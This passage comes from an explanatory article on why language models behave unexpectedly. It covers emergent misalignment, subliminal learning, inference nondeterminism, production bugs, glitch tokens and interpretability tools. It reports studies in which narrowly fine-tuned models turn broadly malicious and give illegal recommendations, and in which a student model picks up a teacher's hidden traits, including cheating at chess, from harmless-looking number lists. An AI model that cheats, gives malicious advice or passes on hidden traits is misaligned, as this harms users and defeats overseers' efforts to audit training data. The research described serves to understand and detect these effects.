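Raising or lowering a feature and seeing the behaviour change accordingly is much better evidence of cause than a correlation. However, the researchers named the features by interpreting sample documents, and no single feature reproduces the whole effect. Raising the toxic persona feature led to illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while models trained on bad advice showed both. Several features probably contribute, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how these relate to behaviour.

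The comparison may still be useful as an early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were incorrect, although the model still passed the behavioural tests. Misalignment appeared in those tests when 25% of the examples were incorrect for health advice, and 75% for code.

It is less clear how deep the change goes. Wang and colleagues took a model with a misalignment score of 17.7% and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, the score had fallen to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recoveries at first, but attributes them largely to differences in response length in the training data. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

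### Why training picks the broad change

Personas explain how narrow training could have broad effects, but they don't explain why it must. The rule "write insecure code" fits the 6,000 examples as well as "be malicious" does. This is another case of underspecification, so something other than the examples must determine which rule the model learns.

The network can learn the narrow rule. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models fine-tuned on bad medical advice with a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as a model's output probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty was added to preserve behaviour in other domains, and the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

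Ordinary training does not seem to find this solution by itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a range of learning schedules but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. The way a network represents a question beforehand therefore seems to affect how much the training changes its answer.

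*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the general and narrow solutions and finds the general one "measurably more stable and more efficient". This helps to explain why an optimiser would settle on it, but not why the network is arranged so that becoming generally malicious is a more efficient change than becoming bad at one task. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result.

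*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reasons for such broad generalisation as still contested. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The 20% figure is therefore best read as the result of one particular test. Comparing it with the figures for the original model and the controls is more informative, since they all came from the same test.

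### Subliminal learning

Someone reading the insecure code or the bad medical advice could see that something was wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they named subliminal learning, where the training data look entirely harmless.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. They used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue thousands of lists of random-looking three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student model, initially a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the 10,000 remaining examples and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

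The student often names the teacher's animal, sometimes in enthusiastic answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Nief and colleagues used a Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the most favourable of the study's standard settings.

The numbers do not seem to work as a code that any reader could learn. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), even shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal. Betley and colleagues ran a superficially similar experiment in which GPT-4o became misaligned after training on number lists written by a teacher instructed to be evil. But those lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which have unpleasant associations for anyone.

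Whether a preference passes from one model to another depends heavily on whether they share a starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recall that in the original experiments a preference for owls passed between models with the same starting model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the lists had contained an ordinary hidden message about owls, any capable model should have been able to pick it up.

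*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer even between different base models. It also discusses phantom transfer, a related experiment in which a teacher model's preference passes through its answers to ordinary instructions and can reach unrelated models. Later investigation found that this seemingly clean data contained faint traces of the preference, which human readers and language models could often identify.

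### What one gradient step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows why a shared starting point could matter. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the theorem in terms of small changes to the weights.

Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training has then moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any chosen inputs, the teacher's outputs change by approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs. If it minimises the squared difference, its weights move by

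δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's movement. If the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs, the student moves at least partly in the same direction. This holds whatever the inputs are about, so training a student to match the teacher's outputs on number lists or random noise could move its weights towards those of a model that favours owls.

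The theorem applies only if the two models start from the same weights, because the same adjustment can have quite different effects in another network. Both movements must also be small enough for the approximation to hold. The theorem covers a single step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and each later step starts from different weights. Even when the theorem holds, a small movement in the teacher's direction may not visibly change behaviour.

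Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many training steps. They used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. They trained one copy, the teacher, on digits. A second copy, the student, started from the same random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit.

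At each step, the researchers compared the direction that reduced the copying error with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (where 1 would mean the same direction), but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed this overlap from every update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. In this network, the small but persistent overlap caused the transfer.

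The theorem is harder to apply to the cat-loving teachers. A teacher that has only received a system prompt has the same weights as the student before training, so applying the theorem requires connecting the effect of a prompt to a change in weights.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

In 2026, two groups proposed much narrower explanations of subliminal learning. Both depend on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

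A network stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, called full fine-tuning here, can change every number in them. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls the size of the addition. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, but a LoRA add-on of rank 8 has only 64,000 to train. A low rank lets each matrix change in only a few directions.

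Nief and colleagues varied the rank and measured how often the student mentioned wolves:

| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the surrounding text. A student trained at rank 8 with a system prompt that named it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with the usual prompt, most of the effect remained when the researchers switched off the LoRA add-on everywhere except at the word "Qwen". They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings and context.

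Some of Nief and colleagues' results widen the original finding. Cloud and colleagues had found transfer to the open Qwen model for only four animals, all at rank 8, but Nief and colleagues found it for others, such as eagles, at higher ranks. They could not explain the strong effects in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) investigate how the transfer happens. They measured the average difference in the teacher's internal activity with and without the cat prompt. This difference is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's activity to shift its behaviour, much as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona feature.

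They then removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, leaving the cat prompt in place, and the student hardly acquired the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the direction instead, the student acquired the preference. Training had given the student a closely matching direction of its own, and cancelling that part of the change removed more than half of its preference for cats.

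This explains how a teacher with only a system prompt can influence the student. The prompt acts roughly like a constant push on the network's activity that slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student can most easily reproduce those numbers by building the same push into its weights, which also affects its answers to questions about animals.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For four of the sixteen animals tested on Qwen, including frogs and giraffes, adding the steering vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred through numbers. The account also explains why transfer requires a shared model, because the push affects number-writing differently in each network. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything, since it does not fully reproduce the preference for cats in Qwen.

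Like Nief and colleagues, they saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. They also found that transfer required an optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step size separately for each weight. If both groups were right, a developer could avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues challenged this in November 2026, pointing out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

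Feng and colleagues then used 500,000 different lists and found that full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent, without Adam's scaling, worked too once there were enough different examples, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor a particular optimiser. The researchers picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so a typical developer should not expect the same figures. They also tested students under the same system prompt as in training, so their results do not contradict the finding that context matters.

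One possible explanation is that the hidden preference is a simple way to fit the data. A network with plenty of freedom and few examples can memorise the lists. A network trained through a restricted add-on, or on too many lists to memorise easily, does better to learn the preference that made the teacher write them. In support of this, penalties that discouraged large changes to the weights also strengthened the transfer.

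This need not conflict with the medical advice experiment, in which a penalty kept the change narrow. That penalty specifically preserved the model's behaviour on other subjects, whereas a penalty on the size of the change only favours a simple solution, which may be the broad one.

The idea that one direction carries the trait also has problems. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in text, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions, after filtering out anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 26.6%. A different LoRA setup raised accuracy to 59.8%. The best single steering vector they could construct reached only 48.8%, so some of what the student learned was more complicated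 than adding a fixed vector to its activations.

A student model can also pick up a conditional habit from number lists written by a teacher model. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the numbers in its lists then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and a student trained in a similar way on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. In both experiments, the student started from the same model as the teacher.

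These results make it harder to trace odd behaviour back to training data. The tool that linked Tülu 3's faults to its training examples relied on a language model's descriptions of them, and a description of these number lists would not mention cats, French or chess. Inspecting the data is also not enough, because Feng and colleagues found that the same lists can transfer a preference strongly under one training setup and barely under another. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a trait can pass from a judge model to a student through the judge's scores alone, so there may be no suspicious document to find.

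## Can the surprise come from the software around the model?

A change in the software that prepares the text, does the network's arithmetic or picks the tokens can alter or garble a reply even when the model's weights stay the same. The cause of a strange reply may therefore be in this software, where a search of the training data would not find it.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies

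The same prompt often produces different replies even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers.

Computers do this arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 rather than 1,253.4. This means that the order of the additions can change the answer:

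(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 disappears because it is too small to register next to 1e20. In the second, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

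Every score a network gives a token depends on many sums like these, so adding the numbers in a different order shifts the scores slightly. This usually doesn't change the output. But if two tokens have almost the same score, the shift can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

Some programs divide a sum among the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) and add the results in whatever order the cores finish. This is the usual explanation for why the order of addition changes from one request to the next, but Thinking Machines points out that a language model typically uses no such operation when it computes a reply. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last bit, even though many cores were running at once.

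The order actually depends on the batch size. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. In one demonstration, researchers multiplied a row of numbers by a table, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two answers should have matched, but they differed by as much as 1,669. (The example added up thousands of products of numbers as large as 1,000, so the errors in a real model should be much smaller.)

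Other people's traffic determines the batch size, so a user's reply can vary even though no step in the computation is random.

The researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

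They then ran the test again with batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical. This covers only one prompt and one model, but it is a very clean test of the explanation.

The fix makes the software slower, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In September 2025, a server running a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with ordinary code. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The researchers had not tried hard to make either version fast.

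Small numerical differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate the model's answers and another to update its weights. The two programs hold the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities, so the updates are based on probabilities that don't quite match those used to generate the answers. In a mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training. It did not collapse when the researchers made the two programs agree exactly, or when they applied a standard correction for the mismatch.

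### Three bugs at once

The differences in the Feynman replies were harmless, but such variation makes real faults harder to find. If a prompt gets a bad reply and then a good one, an engineer can't immediately tell whether something is broken.

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. They were right, although such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Anthropic's first notice, which Willison quotes, attributed 56.5 hours of poor replies from Claude Opus 4.1 to an update to the software that runs the models. Anthropic's fuller diagnosis came later, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes three separate bugs that overlapped in time.

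The first began on 5 August, when the system that distributes requests started wrongly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load made this error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before, so some people got poor replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

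On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who had asked a question in English sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programs the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug's history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that at temperature zero, the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates. They added a workaround, and by August 2025 they thought they understood the cause. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to make them faster. As a result, parts of the program that should have identified the same token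 as most likely sometimes identified different ones.

On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

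The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short program that gave wrong answers on TPUs and right ones on ordinary processors, which is very strong evidence that it lay outside the weights. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where the company reversed the change as a precaution.

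Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A single wrong token may not make the final answer wrong, so scores on a benchmark that checks only final answers can look normal. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the replies that users were complaining about.

The symptoms looked random to Anthropic because three bugs were causing them at the same time. Each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates, so no single explanation fitted all the reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed ordinary.

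### The same symptoms from other causes

A few weeks later, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, sometimes switched from English to another language, such as Korean, mid-sentence. This resembles the Thai characters in Claude's replies, but OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) attributes it to a different part of the software. Codex uses a version of constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. A bug in that process produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes continued them in another language. The problem affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

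That bug could not explain most of the complaints, and OpenAI found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the company stopped using it. Performance also fell when a conversation grew so long that Codex repeatedly had to replace it with a summary to free up space. More people were having such conversations, so the average experience could get worse even if nobody changed the model.

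In 2026, Anthropic had another series of complaints, this time about its own coding agent, Claude Code. Developers who called the same models directly were unaffected, which pointed to the product around the models rather than the weights or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identifies three changes:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses sometimes made the program appear frozen.
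- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from any conversation that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final replies under 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between its uses of tools under 25. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made its code worse.

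Only the second of the three was a programming error. The other two were deliberate trade-offs that turned out worse than expected. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the word limits. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the word-limit instruction four days after introducing it.

The deletion bug was much harder to find. It got past human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test, and it appeared only in conversations that had gone idle. Two unrelated changes also made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One was an experiment running only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty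 code along with the related code needed to understand it, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Glitch tokens

Some surprises come from a mismatch between a language model's tokenizer and its network, which developers build at different times. They build the tokenizer before training the model, usually by a method called byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, until common strings become single tokens. The network then learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it.

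If a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the network, it gets its own token, but training barely moves that token's embedding from its initial value. The network's response to the token is therefore largely accidental. People call these glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" while grouping the embeddings of OpenAI's older GPT models by similarity. The strings kept turning up near the centre of the whole set. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat these two, it returned "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. A version of GPT-3 responded to other strings with a statement that it couldn't hear, the spelling of an unrelated word, or an insult directed at the researchers.

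They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused trouble. About 241 of these merely confused ChatGPT. Many were fragments that rarely appear alone, such as "bsite", which it completed to "website". The other 133 or so caused the stranger behaviour. OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

Readers soon traced several of the strings to an online forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. The most active members had posted tens of thousands of times, so their usernames could easily have become single tokens. If OpenAI later left these posts out of the training text, the names would rarely have appeared in it. This explanation fits the evidence well, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it without the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also gives the more general explanation that such tokens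 appear too rarely in the pre-training text.

Some of these replies also changed between attempts at temperature zero, which puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins. GPT-3 answered one string with "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Batch size may be the reason, because it can affect rounding. If the network has learned almost nothing about a token, several replies could have nearly equal scores, and a tiny rounding difference would be enough to change which one it gives.

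Glitch tokens still occur in recent models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models with public weights, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed at any of these. Depending on the model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary met this definition.

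Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because the definition is much broader than the one from 2023. Of the tokens it covers, 15% to 29%, depending on the model, failed only at counting characters, which language models often get wrong. Many others are probably word fragments like "bsite". Still, some of the failures matter in ordinary use. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons.

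The tokenizer alone does not determine how often a model fails. Two Llama models with the same vocabulary had different failure rates, 17.2% for the one with 8 billion weights and 12.4% for the one with 70 billion. But Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average without changing the weights. Their method finds another way to split a glitch token's string into tokens that the model handles well, and substitutes those tokens whenever the glitch token appears. In those cases the model could evidently handle the text, and the problem was how the text had been split.

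There is less evidence about the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the weights and most reports come from individual users. In July 2026, users found that sending Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below" followed by a dash made it answer prompts that nobody had written. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes sending the model punctuation 649 times. One message of three dashes produced roughly 5,000 tokens about a cartographer.

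Dashes and ordinary words are among the most common strings, so too little training on them cannot be the cause, even though some people describe this as another glitch token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) suggests that the model treats the user's message as unfinished and continues it, as a model fresh from pre-training would. That would explain why the model, when asked, attributes the invented prompt to the user. But this is a guess made without examining the model's internals, and it doesn't explain why these particular messages have the effect.

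### Does changing anything change everything?

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google proposed the principle that changing anything in a machine-learning system changes everything. They were thinking mainly of models that combine many inputs, where altering one input can change how much the model relies on all the others. The principle also applies to the software around a language model.

If "everything" means the exact wording of replies, the principle is almost literally true. Even if nobody changes the system, a few more users on the same server can be enough to change a model's answer about where Feynman was born from "Queens" to "New York City".

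Changes to the software around a model can make its output worse, but they do not always do so. While looking for the cause of the Codex complaints, OpenAI compared the tokens reaching its models across several months of software versions. It found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. After further analysis, the company concluded that these had not affected performance, though such a small change might have. Two months of changes to the prompt had not made Codex worse either. However, a single instruction about length did make Claude Code worse.

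Tang and colleagues' first attempt to repair glitch tokens shows why it is hard to tell in advance which changes will matter. They deleted the rules that created those tokens. In the smaller Llama model, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, so the total number of faults rose. One normal token that broke, in a Qwen model, was "Infrastructure". The tokenizer built it from "rastructure", which was a glitch token. Without that step, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the tests on it.

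Their later method avoided this by leaving the rules alone and replacing only the glitch tokens. No normal token got worse in any of the ten models. So engineers can keep some changes local, provided they know what else depends on the part they are changing. Anthropic's engineers did not know what depended on their workaround, because it was suppressing a fault that nobody had discovered.

To have less to keep track of, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags during its investigation and planned to remove 80 more. Feature flags are settings that switch parts of a program on or off, and 60 of them allow about 10^18 combinations, far too many to test.

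## Why can't developers read the reason off the model's internals?

A developer who has a model's weights can look at every number in it. After a strange reply, they can run the same prompt again and record every neuron's activation at every token. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on one number, its activation. The developer can also change any of these numbers and see what happens, which a brain scientist can rarely do.

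But the numbers have no labels, so to explain a reply, someone has to connect certain activations with things people can understand, such as a rhyme or the state of Texas. The simplest approach is to see which inputs activate each neuron. This has worked for some neurons in image networks, such as those that respond to curves or dogs' snouts. In language models, though, researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

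### More features than neurons

A common explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a direction in activation space (a particular pattern of activation across many neurons) and the directions overlap.

Suppose a tiny network has only two neurons to keep track of five topics. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, so each topic can have its own arrow from the centre. If the five arrows have length 1 and are evenly spaced, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. When a text is about one topic, the point is at the tip of that topic's arrow, and when a text is about two topics, the network adds their arrows.

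To find out how strongly a topic is present, the network multiplies the point's coordinates by the arrow's coordinates and adds the results. This is called a dot product. It gives the following readings:

| Topic | Direction | Text about French | Text about French and chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Cooking | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Chess | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Weather | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
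| Python | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

For the text about French, the readings for cooking and Python are false signals, or interference. The network can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. Only French then remains, at 0.69. But if the text is about both French and chess, the same procedure removes both and leaves cooking, which does not appear in the text.

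This arrangement therefore works only if two topics rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which caused some interference.

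In such a network, a single neuron has no clear meaning. The first neuron in the example is the horizontal coordinate, which is positive for French, cooking and Python and negative for chess and the weather. A researcher would first need to find the five arrows, and the list of activations doesn't identify them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in toy networks, but said it was very unclear how far this applied to real ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field overestimated superposition. His view carries some weight because he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later part of the network reads that combination as a car.

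Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, often with related secondary ones, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and how much of a neuron's weaker activity is included.

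Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition, and that features can overlap in parts of a network that have no natural neurons to inspect. One such part is the running total that a language model's layers pass to one another. Even with over a million legible neurons, developers would still need to explain how those neurons work together to produce a particular reply.

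### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

Sparse autoencoders, like the one OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature, are an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the network. The autoencoder first converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

*E*, *b* and *D* are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

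‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example with five topics, a successful autoencoder would find the five arrows and describe the text about French with one active feature instead of two neuron activations.

Researchers then name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The names can be wrong even when the texts are simple. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features involved in addition, where they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. One feature they had labelled "sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features connected with refusals, where nobody can check every possible input.

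Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary (the set of features) before training, and this choice partly determines which features they find and how many. With a larger dictionary, one general feature often splits into several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. A specific feature can also replace a general one in some cases, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

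In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these features on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector had not trained on. A linear probe, which learns one weight for each activation from labelled examples, did better than the features. The probe's success showed that the information was in the activations, but the autoencoder had lost some of it or scattered it across many features. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

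This is good evidence against using the features as detectors when labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence against using them to study unexpected behaviour, because a probe can only detect something that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature without knowing in advance to look for it.

The features an autoencoder finds may come from the tool rather than the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features, and autoencoders often failed to recover those features. They also tested autoencoders in which some parts were left random instead of being trained on the network. These scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on standard measures, such as how easily the features could be interpreted. The fact that a feature looks meaningful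 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Changing the feature and checking whether the effect matches a prediction is still informative, provided that changes of the same size in random directions do not have the same effect.

Some newer methods don't use a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn activations into a written description that has to contain enough information to rebuild them, so researchers don't have to name each feature. But a description can be good enough to rebuild most of the activations and still contain false statements, so its claims need the same experimental checks.

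### How an attribution graph works

A list of active features does not show which of them caused the output. To trace the causes, Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another and the next token on a single prompt. Anthropic used them in the experiments on Dallas and on rhyme.

Take the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues explain the completion as follows:

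1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder predicts what a block of neurons will do with them, using a small number of active features, so it can stand in for the block. Replacing all such blocks gives a "replacement model" made of features.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record where the replacement's predictions are wrong. They add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", so that the final output matches exactly.
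3. They hold the attention pattern fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, and the pattern determines how much each position receives from the others.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one. With the attention pattern fixed, this is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
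5. They remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
6. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths. They run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym.

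The same method shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel computations. Some features give the rough size of the answer, while others combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5. This differs from both the method taught in schools and the model's explanation when asked. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work on other models.

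### How much of the computation the graphs capture

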